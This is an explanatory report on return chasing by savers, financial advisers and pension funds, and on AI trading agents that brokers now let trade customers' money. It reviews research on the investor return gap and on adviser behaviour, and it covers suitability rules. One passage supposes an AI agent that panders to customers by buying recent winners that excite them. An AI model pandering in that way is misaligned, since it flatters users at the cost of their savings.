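# Guarding Delegated AI Agents Against Return Chasing with Users' Money

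## What is return chasing, and what changes when an AI agent holds the money?

Return chasing means buying an investment because its recent return was high, to a greater extent than the evidence on future returns justifies. A typical example is a saver who moves money into a technology fund only because they read that it gained 40% last year. Private investors do this with their own savings, and financial advisers do it with their clients' money. They do it because they extrapolate, meaning they expect recent returns to continue and give too much weight to the latest ones.

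Since 2026, ordinary investors have been able to hand such decisions to AI trading agents, which several brokers now let customers connect to accounts with real money in them. An agent is built on a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. It takes an instruction in plain English, works out what to buy or sell, and sends the order. If the model tends to predict that recent winners will keep winning, the agent invests the customer's money accordingly, perhaps without the customer having asked for that.

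### Momentum rules and changed circumstances

Investors who buy something that has just gone up may be following a momentum strategy rather than chasing returns. Momentum is the measured tendency of some assets that did well over recent months to keep doing well for a while. A momentum investor trades on it by a rule set in advance, which fixes the look-back period, the size of each position and the date of sale. For example, the investor might rank several hundred stocks by their return over the past year, buy the top tenth, hold them for a set number of months, then rank again. A return chaser usually has no such rule, and in particular no plan for selling.

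Other investors buy an asset after its price rises because their own circumstances have changed. A client who inherits money at 35 and will not need it for thirty years may sensibly hold more shares than before. If she buys them in a good year for shares, her brokerage statement will look just like a return chaser's. It helps to ask whether an investor would have made the same trade after a poor year. This client would have. A momentum investor would not have, but can point to the rule behind the trade and the data supporting it.

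How useful those data are depends on the horizon. Jegadeesh and Timan, in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (1993), sorted US stocks by their returns over the previous three to twelve months and found that the winners kept beating the losers over the next three to twelve. Part of that gain disappeared in the following two years. The pattern reverses over longer periods. De Bondt and Thaler, in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (1985), found that the worst stocks of the past three years beat the best by about 25 percentage points over the next three. Individual stocks have also tended to reverse from one month to the next. Past returns are weaker evidence for funds. Carhart, in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), traced most of the apparent persistence of good funds' performance to momentum in the stocks they happened to hold and to differences in cost.

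These are averages over large groups of stocks, and trading costs reduce them. Momentum strategies have also suffered sudden heavy losses, notably when markets rebounded in 2009. Still, some evidence supports buying many of last year's best stocks and selling them on schedule. There is very little evidence for picking the fund with the best five-year record, or for buying a single stock after a good quarter and keeping it for years, and the long-horizon evidence leans against both.

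### The fund's return and the client's return

Suppose a fund gains 40% in one year and loses 20% in the next. A dollar left in it for both years grows to $1.12 (1.40 × 0.80), a return of about 5.8% a year. This annual figure is the time-weighted return, which funds normally report. It measures the return of the investment itself, regardless of when investors deposit or withdraw money.

Now take a client who puts in $1,000 at the start. After a year she has $1,400, likes what she sees and adds $9,000. The $10,400 then falls by 20%, to $8,320. She has paid in $10,000 and lost $1,680 in a fund that went up. Her money-weighted return, which counts when the money went in and came out, is the annual rate *r* that turns her deposits into her final balance:

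1,000 × (1 + *r*)² + 9,000 × (1 + *r*) = 8,320

The solution is a loss of about 15.5% a year. Most of her money was in the fund only for the bad year, so that year had the most effect on her result. If she had kept the $9,000 in a bank account paying no interest, she would have finished with $10,120, so the late deposit cost her $1,800.

Timing can also work in the client's favour, since investors who buy low and sell high can earn more than the funds they hold (Padmanabhan, Panis and Tardiff, 2017, *The Ability of Investors to Time Purchases and Sales of Mutual Funds*). On the usual measure, though, timing lowers returns on average. In *Mind the Gap 2026*, a study for the research firm Morningstar, Ptak (2026) compared fund returns with investor returns across nearly 23,000 US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which trade on an exchange like shares). Over the ten years to December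 2025, the funds returned 9.9% a year and the average dollar in them earned 8.7%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the investor return gap. Morningstar found gaps of 1.1 to 1.7 points for each of the four preceding ten-year periods.

Ptak's figures do not fit well with reading the 1.2 points as the cost of return chasing. The gap for all funds together is at least as wide as the gap within almost every group of funds (0.4 points for US stock funds, 1.0 for taxable bond funds), which suggests that much of the overall gap arose from money moving between groups. Over the decade, savers withdrew a net $1.55 trillion from the US stock funds in the sample, which returned 13.3% a year, and added $1.45 trillion to the taxable bond funds, which returned 3.0%. Return chasers would have moved money in the opposite direction. Ageing savers reducing their risk seem a likelier explanation, and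 some of the money withdrawn from stock funds may have gone into funds too new for the sample.

Chasing is easier to see in narrower products. Ptak also looked at the first ETFs to hold bitcoin, from their listing in January 2024 to June 2026. The funds returned 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them lost about 5.8% a year. Investors deposited the most after bitcoin had climbed, in early 2024 and again in the first half of 2025, and withdrew money after the price fell. The gap was wider for an ETF that doubles the daily moves of shares in Coinbase, a crypto exchange. Over three years, the fund returned 47.6% a year, while the average dollar in it lost more than 38% a year.

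### How much of the gap is bad timing?

A gap can appear even when the client has done herself no harm. If the fund in the example had gained 5% in the second year instead of losing 20%, its time-weighted return would be 21.2% a year and her money-weighted return 8.3%. If her money would also have earned 5% anywhere else, she lost nothing by putting the $9,000 in the fund. The gap of almost 13 points arises because the fund's 40% gain came before she invested that money.

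In *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, Fulkerson, Jordan and two colleagues (2026) apply this objection to Morningstar's previous report, which also showed a gap of 1.2 points. They split the gap into a part due to poor returns after investors buy and a part due to good returns before they buy. Only the first part, which they estimate at 0.10% a year, makes investors poorer. In *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, their co-author Riley (2026) explains the rest as a "hindsight effect". He argues that even if fund returns were purely random, people who chased past returns would show a large gap without being any poorer for it.

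Before this dispute, Hayley (2019) showed in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects* that the gap is a biased measure for this reason. The paper also showed that an earlier correction left a second bias in the same direction because it used average returns from the period under study. This casts doubt on the older estimates too. Probably the best known is from Friesen and Sapp (2007), who studied 7,125 funds from 1991 to 2004. According to CXO Advisory's summary, they estimated that poor timing cost investors 1.56% a year and that withdrawals were worse timed than purchases.

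Morningstar has conceded part of the critique. Three months after it appeared, Ptak warned against treating the gap as proof that investors behave badly. He notes that someone who invests part of every paycheck can show a gap, and that an investor who buys after a rise has not lost the earlier gains, since the newly invested dollars "earn whatever comes next". He still counts return chasing among the causes of the gap.

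In *Dumb Money* (2008), Frazzini and Lamont avoided the hindsight problem by looking only at returns after savers had moved their money. For each US stock, they compared mutual funds' actual ownership with an estimate of what it would have been if every fund had received new money in proportion to its size. The difference reflected savers' preference for some funds over others. Stocks whose fund ownership had increased most for this reason over several years went on to do worse than the rest. Frazzini and Lamont concluded that savers reduce their long-run wealth by moving between funds. The effect overlaps with the known tendency of expensive growth stocks to have weak later returns, and the data end in the early 2000s. But the criticism of Morningstar's method does not apply here, because the loss is measured in later returns.

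The average fund saver probably loses far less than 1.2 points a year to bad timing, and 0.1 may be nearer the mark. But these averages are a poor guide to volatile assets that are easy to trade. Morningstar's gap is 0.4 points for the steadiest fifth of funds and 2.1 for the most volatile fifth, though some of that difference must also be hindsight effect, since bigger swings arithmetically produce bigger gaps. The bitcoin case is harder to dismiss, because the average dollar lost money in a fund that rose, as in the first version of the worked example. AI trading agents deal in single stocks, options and crypto, so bitcoin ETFs are a closer comparison for them than the average fund.

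### Chatbot, robo-adviser, agent

People have delegated investment decisions to software in different degrees, and return chasing can enter at a different point in each.

A chatbot only answers questions. A customer may ask whether a fund is a good buy and get a reply that relies on last year's performance, but she still has to open her brokerage app and place the order herself. Many people will not bother, and some will reconsider before placing it.

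A robo-adviser is an automated service that allocates and rebalances a customer's portfolio by fixed rules after a questionnaire. These rules tend to work against return chasing because rebalancing sells assets that have risen. If a portfolio starts with $60 in shares and $40 in bonds, and the shares rise by 40% while the bonds stay flat, shares make up $84 of $124, or 68%. The service then sells $9.60 of shares to return to its 60% target. The software doesn't chase returns itself, but chasing can still come in through the firm that chose the allocation, or through a customer who retakes the questionnaire in a good year and reports a higher tolerance for risk.

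An AI trading agent has to interpret its customer's instructions. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce exposure if volatility increases dramatically. The customer has left the agent to decide what counts as dramatic, which holdings to cut, and by how much.

Instructions vary a good deal in how much they leave the agent to interpret. The brokerage app Robinhood gives some samples in its *Agentic Trading overview*. One is to buy $100 of a given stock every time its price drops by 2% or more in a day. Another is to rebalance to 20% in one stock and 80% in a second. An older robo-adviser could carry out either, and neither leaves room for a view on what will go up. A third is to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Here the model picks the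 stocks using news, which tends to cover companies whose shares have moved.

### What the 2026 products let an agent do

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect outside AI agents such as Claude or ChatGPT to its platform. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems take actions in other applications. The customer opens a separate account and deposits money, and the agent can trade only with that money (Robinhood, 2026). She gets a phone notification for every trade, can follow the agent's orders, profits and losses live in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

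The separation applies only to trading, so an outside agent can still read the positions, balances, order history and watchlists of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The functions in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include fetching live prices alongside the previous day's close and placing or cancelling an order. Simulating an order to see any warnings is a separate function from placing it.

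Approval was the loosest of the original controls. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* described agents that must preview certain trades and wait for the customer's consent. But the customer can waive this step, and Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation. The company also holds the customer responsible for every trade.

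On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the app, so customers need no outside software. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described watching a demonstration in which the user named the agent and chose between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Users can cap how much the agent trades at a time. By default they must approve each trade, but they can switch this off at any time. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, whereas the company said only that the product would reach eligible US customers "soon". By the end of October Robinhood was offering it in the app.

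Two additions from the same announcement are relevant to return chasing. The first is a set of paid data feeds for the agent, including a "Viral Stocks Detector", at $8 a month, which tracks social-media chatter about thousands of US stocks, and a Nasdaq service that tracks where other investors are putting their money. An agent that trades on such feeds will get the most information about whatever is already popular. The second addition, called Loops, would let customers set a strategy as a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight. Loops were still "coming soon" at the end of October.

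By mid-November, according to the comparison site Finder, the service let agents trade options and crypto as well as stocks, and about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, up from 150,000 in September. Their trades came to more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $8,000 an account. Trade approvals were still rolling out to customers with outside agents. Customers without the feature who want to check each trade first must rely on the agent to follow their instructions.

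Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood says that agents use its tools that often, and a tool call may be just a price check. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 calls per account per day. Agents presumably make most of these calls to look at the market, which they do far more often than a person with a job could.

Other firms offer similar arrangements. Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, and The News International reports that it lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major assistants for analysing portfolios and initiating trades. The same article lists the safeguards becoming standard across the industry: caps on order size, a block on withdrawals, no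 leveraged trades, and approval before the agent sells a long-term holding. Webull also lets customers use their own agent and allows it to trade futures, which Robinhood did not yet allow in mid-November. According to Finder's comparison, Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps.

Nearly all of these controls limit how much an agent can lose or how long it can go on losing. Only per-trade approval gives anyone a chance to question the agent's reason for a purchase, and the customer reviewing it may favor recent winners as much as the model does. The separate account also adds a new way to chase returns, because its owner decides how much to deposit and when, and the app shows her the agent's profits. If she starts with $1,000, sees the agent make 40% and then adds $9,000, she is chasing the agent's returns just as the client in the worked example chased the fund's.

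## Do human advisers chase returns, and why?

The best data on the subject, which come from Canada, suggest that advisers on average chase returns, both with their clients' money and with their own savings. Many people hire an adviser partly to protect themselves from their own bad timing, since an adviser usually knows more about investing than the client and can talk her out of buying a fund that has already had its best year.

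Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied records from two Canadian mutual fund dealers, whose advisers sell funds from many providers. The records cover 488,263 clients from January 1999 to December 2013. They also include the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers who kept their own savings at their firm. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it, so it gives a fairly good idea of what the adviser thought was worth buying.

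Most of the clients were ordinary savers. The median account held 23,500 Canadian dollars, and 85% of clients had a retirement plan. The advisers could recommend any mutual fund but no individual stocks, and they could not trade at their own discretion. They earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law required them to make suitable recommendations but did not impose a fiduciary duty.

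### How strongly advisers favor last year's winners

To measure return chasing, the researchers ranked all mutual funds by their after-cost return over the previous year and gave each fund a percentile. A person's score is the average percentile of the funds they bought. An adviser who bought three funds at the 45th, 65th and 79th percentiles would score 63. Anyone choosing funds at random would score about 50. An AI agent's purchases could be scored the same way.

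In the detailed 2018 draft of their study, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero report an average score of 60 for clients and 63 for advisers. The gap is small but statistically clear, and it suggests that advisers were, if anything, keener on recent winners than their clients were. The gap was wider for funds that an adviser bought while none of his clients were buying or holding them, which ranked about five points higher than funds that only clients bought.

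A score of 60 or 63 is a moderate lean toward funds with high past returns, and some of it may not be return chasing. The measure ranks all kinds of funds together, so a person who buys mainly stock funds will score above 50 after a good year for stocks and below 50 after a bad one, even without looking at past returns. It also doesn't record why people bought their funds. Comparing people who bought in the same years is therefore more informative than measuring their distance from 50.

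These investors were probably not following a momentum strategy. The returns on both groups' portfolios moved slightly against those of a standard momentum strategy, while a successful momentum investor's returns would have moved with them. Clients' purchases and sales together came to about 32% of their portfolios' value each year, so they must have held the typical fund for several years, and momentum in stocks has usually faded by then.

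Linnainmaa and colleagues also found that, after all fees, clients' portfolios returned about 3% a year less than benchmarks of similar risk. The advisers' own portfolios did about as badly (3.2% and 3.0%), even counting the commissions they earned on their personal purchases. These figures are relative to the benchmarks, so the accounts did not necessarily lose money.

Fees account for most of the 3% shortfall. The average fund bought by clients charged 2.36% a year, and before fees, neither clients' nor advisers' returns differed from the benchmarks by a statistically significant amount. Nearly everyone in the sample paid fees of this kind, since index funds and similar passive products made up only 1.5% of clients' investments and 1.2% of advisers'. The study does not separately estimate the cost of return chasing, so the 3% is not a measure of it.

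### How an adviser's habits reach the clients

Advisers and clients could have similar habits without influencing each other. Perhaps savers who like recent winners look for an adviser who likes them too. To examine this, Linnainmaa and colleagues first estimated how much each adviser's clients chased returns compared with similar clients of other advisers:

client's score = adviser effect + effect of client's characteristics + unexplained remainder

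The characteristics include age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge. Together they explain just 1% of the variation in clients' scores. Adding the adviser's identity raises the figure to 16.5%. The second step was to compare each adviser effect with the adviser's own purchases:

adviser effect = constant + 0.24 × adviser's own score + effect of adviser's characteristics + unexplained remainder

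The slope of 0.24 means that if one adviser's personal purchases rank 10 percentile points higher than another's, his clients' purchases rank 2.4 points higher on average. A relation this strong in a sample of almost 2,000 advisers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, an adviser's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between advisers in their clients' scores.

The most convincing test uses only clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or left the industry. Dealers usually hand over an adviser's whole client list at once, so few of these clients can have picked the new adviser for his preference in funds. Of the displaced clients, 85% kept an account at the same dealer, and 87% of those who stayed ended up with the same new adviser.

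Among displaced clients, client identity explains 5.1% of the variation in return chasing, adviser identity explains 19.7%, and the two together explain 29.1%. The slope between advisers' own return chasing and their clients' is 0.29, slightly higher than in the full sample. An earlier draft (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) gives the example of a client who starts to chase returns after moving from an adviser who recommends contrarian trades to one who recommends return-chasing trades.

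Clients also copied particular trades. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one of his clients bought it for the first time in the same month. For the clients of a randomly chosen adviser, the chance never exceeded 4%. Before displaced clients moved to a new adviser, only about 1% of their purchases coincided with a purchase by that adviser. After the move, this share more than quadrupled. Recommendations are a much more plausible explanation for that pattern than shared tastes.

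### Undercover clients

The Canadian records contain trades but no conversations, so Linnainmaa and colleagues had to infer the advice from what clients bought. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, observed the advice directly. They trained auditors to pose as ordinary savers and sent them on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Each auditor described a portfolio that the researchers had designed.

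One of these portfolios chased returns. Another held a lot of stock in the saver's employer, which is risky because she could lose her job and her savings at the same time. A third held cheap, well-diversified index funds, and a good adviser would have left it more or less alone.

The portfolios differed in how much an adviser could earn from them. Clients who chase returns trade often, and an adviser on commission can earn money on each trade. A client with employer stock or index funds brings in little until she sells them. If advisers were trying only to correct mistakes, they would have discouraged return chasing and approved of the index funds.

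Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers encouraged clients who chased returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had an index portfolio. Advisers encouraged clients to buy index funds in fewer than one visit in ten. The researchers concluded that advisers fail to correct their clients' biases and often reinforce the ones that serve the advisers' own interests.

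Because the researchers assigned the portfolios, differences in the advice cannot be due to different kinds of savers choosing different advisers. The study's main weakness is that it covers only first meetings in one American city. An adviser may be more agreeable when trying to win a new client than he would be a year later, and the auditors did not go on to invest real money. The Canadian study covers real trades over many years but has no record of who proposed them. In both studies, advisers did little to restrain return chasing.

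### Pension funds

Pension funds and endowments chase returns too, as private savers and their advisers do. A committee usually chooses the outside firms that manage their money, often with a paid consultant and after a formal competition. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 such institutions between 1994 and 2003. They tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin. On average, the new managers did not beat their benchmarks after being hired.

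According to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2006 draft of the study, managers of domestic stocks had outperformed by 12.0% before the institutions hired them and by 0.7% afterwards. Goyal and Wahal also looked at cases where an institution fired one manager and hired another. Had the institution kept the old manager, its excess returns would have been no different, and it would have avoided the trouble and expense of moving the money.

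A follow-up, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023), used a better comparison. For each of 5,245 US hiring decisions between 2002 and 2017, it compared the manager hired with the others who offered the same kind of product at the time. A typical candidate had about a 1% chance of being hired. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised that chance by about 29%, to roughly 1.3%. Personal connections between the manager and the institution or its consultant mattered about as much, and did not lead to better returns either.

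Over the following three years, the chosen managers trailed the alternatives by a total of 0.93%. Public pension systems account for all of this shortfall, and the other institutions' choices did about as well as the managers they had passed over. Institutional Investor reported a larger gap from a separate study by Stewart's group, in which the previous year's star managers attracted almost twice as much new money as the laggards, then trailed them by 3.2 percentage points in the first year.

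These committees have professional help, plenty of time and no sales commission to gain from the managers they hire. That makes it less likely that commissions alone, or the ignorance of small savers, explain return chasing. But committee members may have other private motives, such as protecting their careers. If things go wrong, it is easier to defend having hired a manager with an excellent record than one with three poor years behind him.

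### Commissions

Conflicts of interest do distort advice, and Linnainmaa and colleagues themselves found some of the clearest evidence in funds with a deferred sales charge, which held about 64% of the average client's assets. When a client put $10,000 in one of these funds, the fund company typically paid the adviser $500 at once and a smaller commission every year after that. The client paid nothing at purchase but owed a charge if she sold early. The charge shrank each year and disappeared after about seven years.

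Once the charge had expired, the adviser could move her into another fund at no visible cost to her and collect a second $500. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015), in *Costly Financial Advice*, found that advisers did respond to the expiry by moving clients into new investments. The replacement was almost always a fund of the same style, so the client was not changing her allocation or withdrawing money she needed. The adviser gained from the trade, and the client ultimately paid for it through her fees.

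Commissions better explain why advisers trade than why they buy last year's winners. In the example, the $500 commission is the same whether the new fund ranked first or last the year before. For commissions to explain return chasing, a good recent record must also make a fund easier to sell. That is plausible, and it fits the Boston audit well.

In the same paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues compared how well advisers' pay and advisers' own return chasing predict return chasing by clients. Differences in pay explain 0.4% of the variation, which is evidence that the best-paid advisers are not simply the ones whose clients chase returns the most. Adding the adviser's personal return chasing raises the share explained to 11.2%.

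Commissions may cause more than 0.4% of the chasing. All these advisers worked under much the same commission system, so comparing them cannot reveal an effect the system had on everyone. If commissions encouraged every adviser equally to recommend past winners, pay would explain none of the differences between advisers, yet abolishing commissions would still reduce chasing. Testing this properly would require a comparison with similar advisers who work without commissions.

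### Advisers who follow their own advice

Linnainmaa and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, that advisers sincerely believe in what they recommend. They contrast the advisers with US estate agents. Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that these agents left their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more, as we would expect from agents who know better but have a conflict of interest. The Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients', and chased returns a little more with it.

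A skeptic could reply that an adviser might buy a hot fund for his own portfolio so that he can tell clients he owns it. The researchers tested this in several ways.

In one test, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed advisers after they left the industry. The comparison for return chasing covers 168 people who no longer had clients to impress. Their purchases ranked at the 58th percentile for past returns on average, down from the 63rd while they were advising. The paper calls this a slight moderation, which may understate the change, since the lean towards winners shrank by more than a third when measured from the neutral score of 50. Some of the drop may have come from former advisers moving into bonds, or the job may have encouraged the habit. But most of the lean remained, and the former advisers traded more than before.

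Another test compared advisers by the size of their own portfolios. If advisers invested like their clients only to help make sales, the pretence would cost those with large portfolios more. It should therefore be rarer among them, and their habits should resemble their clients' less. Instead, the resemblance was stronger. The slope linking an adviser's return chasing to that of his clients was 0.11 for advisers with the smallest portfolios relative to their clients' assets and 0.36 for those with the largest.

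The researchers also calculated that advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more if they had held exact copies of their clients' portfolios. An adviser who was only pretending to like bad funds would have had no reason to hold worse ones in their own portfolio.

It is less clear why so many advisers share these beliefs. Their scores changed by only about three points when they started advising. The change is not statistically significant, and the text and table of the 2018 draft disagree on its direction. The small change suggests that the dealers did not train them to chase returns. Linnainmaa and colleagues think it more likely that the job attracts people who believe in picking funds, and that people who believe nobody can beat the market mostly choose other work.

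The companion study, *Retail Financial Advice* by Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017), used much the same data and found that clients and their advisers also take similar amounts of risk. The researchers point out that this does not establish what motivates the advisers, because an adviser could take exactly as much risk as his clients while putting his own savings in cheap index funds and theirs in expensive active ones. The later study ruled out that possibility.

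Advisers' beliefs seem to matter for clients' results. Clients of advisers whose personal portfolios performed in the bottom tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of advisers in the top tenth. Some of this gap must be shared luck, since advisers and clients held many of the same funds. Competition does not appear to solve the problem, because the advisers with the most expensive and least diversified portfolios had, if anything, more clients than the others.

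Linnainmaa and colleagues caution that conflicts of interest may be decisive for some advisers in their sample even if most are sincere, and that advisers at other firms and in other countries may behave differently. The conflict may also lie with the firm, because a company that profits from expensive funds doesn't need dishonest advisers if it can hire people who believe in those funds. The researchers doubt that this happened at the two dealers they studied, where advisers worked more like franchisees than employees and the dealers checked little beyond their licenses.

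The conclusion is convenient for the industry, and Previtero received research funding from Canadian financial firms. But the study also finds that advisers lag their benchmarks by 3% a year with their own money, which does not flatter the industry.

### Trust and the client's wishes

Perhaps advisers chase returns because clients want them to. A client who has just read about a fund that gained 40% may soon leave an adviser who refuses to buy it. In *Money Doctors* (2015), Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny included this idea in a broader theory of why people pay for advice that lowers their returns.

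One account of financial advice assumes that investing makes people anxious and that trusting an adviser makes them less so. Suppose a nervous saver would keep all her money in cash at 2% a year on her own. With an adviser she trusts, she puts 60% of it in stocks, which return 7% a year on average. The portfolio earns 5% before costs (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2). If the funds and the advice cost 2.4%, she keeps 2.6%, which is far less than she could have had with a cheap index fund but more than the 2% she would have earned alone, in return for taking more risk. She may be right to value the adviser.

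The theory could help explain why the Canadian clients stayed with advisers who cost them so much. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that an adviser who holds the same funds as his clients may gain their trust and make them more willing to take risk. But in the example the benefit comes from owning stocks at all, and an adviser could provide it without buying last year's winners. Return chasing enters the model through a separate assumption that clients have biased expectations. Managers then pander to those expectations because clients are more likely to stay with a manager who agrees with them.

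The evidence for pandering is weaker than the evidence for mistaken beliefs. If advisers were giving clients what they asked for, clients should chase returns about as much after changing advisers. But among displaced clients, the adviser's identity explained almost four times as much of the variation in return chasing as the client's did. Advisers who only pandered would also have supported whatever their clients already held, but advisers in Boston went along with the return chasers and argued against other clients' index funds.

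Neither result rules out pandering. The typical client held only three or four funds, so a client's score depends on a few purchases and is a noisy measure of what she wanted. In the Canadian data, an adviser who offers everyone recent winners because most people like them would also look the same as an adviser who believes in them.

Mistaken beliefs probably best explain why some advisers chase returns more than others. Commissions clearly cause some unnecessary trades and may increase return chasing across the industry, though these studies cannot measure by how much. Pandering to clients could add to the differences between advisers or to the overall level of chasing.

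### An adviser without commissions

An AI trading agent may earn no commission at all, and the three explanations lead to different expectations about how it would behave.

If commissions were the main cause of return chasing, it should largely disappear once advisers stop earning them. The closest comparisons give this only modest support. Former advisers still bought funds at the 58th percentile, and pension committees chase returns without earning any commission. An adviser who earns no commission should stop switching clients between near-identical funds when a sales charge expires, since only the adviser gains from it. But an AI agent's supplier may still benefit from frequent trading. A broker that makes money when customers trade, or that sells them data on popular stocks, has a conflict of interest even if the language model earns nothing.

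Ending commissions would not change advisers' mistaken beliefs. An adviser who thinks that strong funds stay strong will recommend them without a commission, even to clients who never asked for them, and will invest his own savings in them. An AI agent would have the same problem if its model overestimated how much recent returns persist. Making the agent cheaper or more loyal to its customer would not correct that error.

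If advisers pander, whether they chase returns would depend on the client. An adviser who wants to please would buy last year's best fund for a client who is excited about it and leave another client's index funds alone. Even without a commission, he would have a motive to do this if he wanted to keep the client, and a company whose subscribers can cancel at any time has the same motive. An agent that pandered would seem sensible to a cautious customer, but it would be least likely to object when a customer most needed it to.

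## What do suitability and best-interest rules require, and do they stop return chasing?

Rules on financial advice mostly address the problems of advisers who put their own pay first and investments that do not fit the client. An adviser who sincerely expects last year's best fund to do best again may cause neither problem. The Canadian advisers chased returns even though they worked under a suitability rule throughout. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK now impose stricter duties. Some of these duties have improved the products clients buy, but there is little evidence that they correct mistaken beliefs.

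### The American rules

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, sets three requirements in its rule *2111. Suitability*. A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits at least some investors, which requires understanding its potential risks and rewards. The recommendation must also suit the particular customer, given her age, finances, other investments, aims, experience, time horizon and tolerance for risk. Finally, a series of trades must not be excessive together, even if each would be suitable alone.

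This rule now covers only a small part of what brokers do. Since June 2020 it has not applied to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, the rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for brokers who advise people on their personal or household investments. A broker must act in such a customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and must not put his own interest ahead of hers. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* lists four obligations that together satisfy the duty:

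- Disclosure. The broker tells the customer in writing about fees, the scope of the service, any limits on what he can recommend, and conflicts of interest.
- Care. The broker uses reasonable diligence, care and skill to meet three tests. These closely follow the suitability rule but replace "suitable" with "in the best interest".
- Conflicts. The firm identifies its conflicts and at least discloses them. It must also mitigate those that tempt individual brokers, and abolish sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.
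- Compliance. The firm maintains and enforces written policies designed to achieve all this.

The regulation defines a conflict as an interest that might incline the broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. A broker who favors a fund because of its commission has a conflict even if he doesn't notice the influence, but a broker who has merely made a bad forecast does not.

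Registered investment advisers, who typically charge a percentage of the client's assets, owe a fiduciary duty instead. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides this into duties of loyalty and care. Care includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and monitoring the client's portfolio when the relationship is ongoing. The SEC can bring a case for negligence without proving intent to harm. In practice, the standards for brokers and advisers have moved close together. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations covers both, and the staff believe both should consider reasonably available alternatives before recommending anything.

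The US Labor Department administers a further law that covers retirement savings. The department's 2024 rule would have made many more people fiduciaries when they advise on these savings. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026), the rule would have applied the highest standard of care even to one-time advice on moving money out of a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement plan. Two federal courts in Texas struck the rule down. The US Department of Labor (2026) removed it in March and has no current plans to write another.

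A five-part test from 1975 again determines who is a fiduciary. It covers only people who give individual investment advice for pay, regularly, and on the mutual understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for the saver's decisions. Someone who advises a worker once, when she changes jobs, often falls outside that definition. Regulation Best Interest still applies if the adviser is a broker recommending securities.

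### The EU and the UK

The EU's suitability rule is part of MiFID II, the directive that has governed investment firms since 2018. Before giving personal advice, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, capacity to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk, and must recommend only what suits them. When a firm advises a client to sell one investment and buy another, a detailed regulation under MiFID II also requires the firm to analyse the costs and benefits and be able to show that the benefits are greater.

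On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted down a directive that would have made major reforms to these rules. The directive lost by 15 votes, though Parliament approved an accompanying proposal for a simpler information document for investment products, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had agreed on the directive in December 2025, and most observers expected the vote to be a formality. Opponents complained of too much bureaucracy and too little protection, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026). *EU Friday* (Mulder, 2026), a public affairs consultant's newsletter that favored the reform, blames lobbying by fund managers. The existing rules stay in force for now, but the legislative procedure is not over (Schebitz, 2026, *Kleinanleger-Schutz*).

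The rejected directive could have made return chasing a little harder. According to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, advisers would have had to recommend the most cost-efficient product unless they could show that a more expensive one might offer "objectively greater benefits". They would also have had to consider, where possible, whether the client needed more diversification. But firms would have had to compare each product's costs and performance with those of similar products. Last year's best fund would presumably have done well in that comparison, and a careless firm could have used the result as a reason to sell it to clients.

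In addition to suitability rules much like the EU's, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied a broader Consumer Duty since July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the outcomes customers actually get. This makes the duty the most promising of these rules for dealing with honest mistakes, because monitoring can reveal poor outcomes even when an adviser believed the advice was good.

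### One purchase of last year's best fund

Suppose a client aged 35 has $50,000 invested, thirty years until retirement and a high tolerance for risk. Her adviser recommends putting $10,000 of that into a technology fund that gained 40% last year, more than any of its competitors. He sincerely believes it will keep outperforming them. He has read the prospectus, tells her about the fees and his commission, and leaves the other $40,000 in diversified funds.

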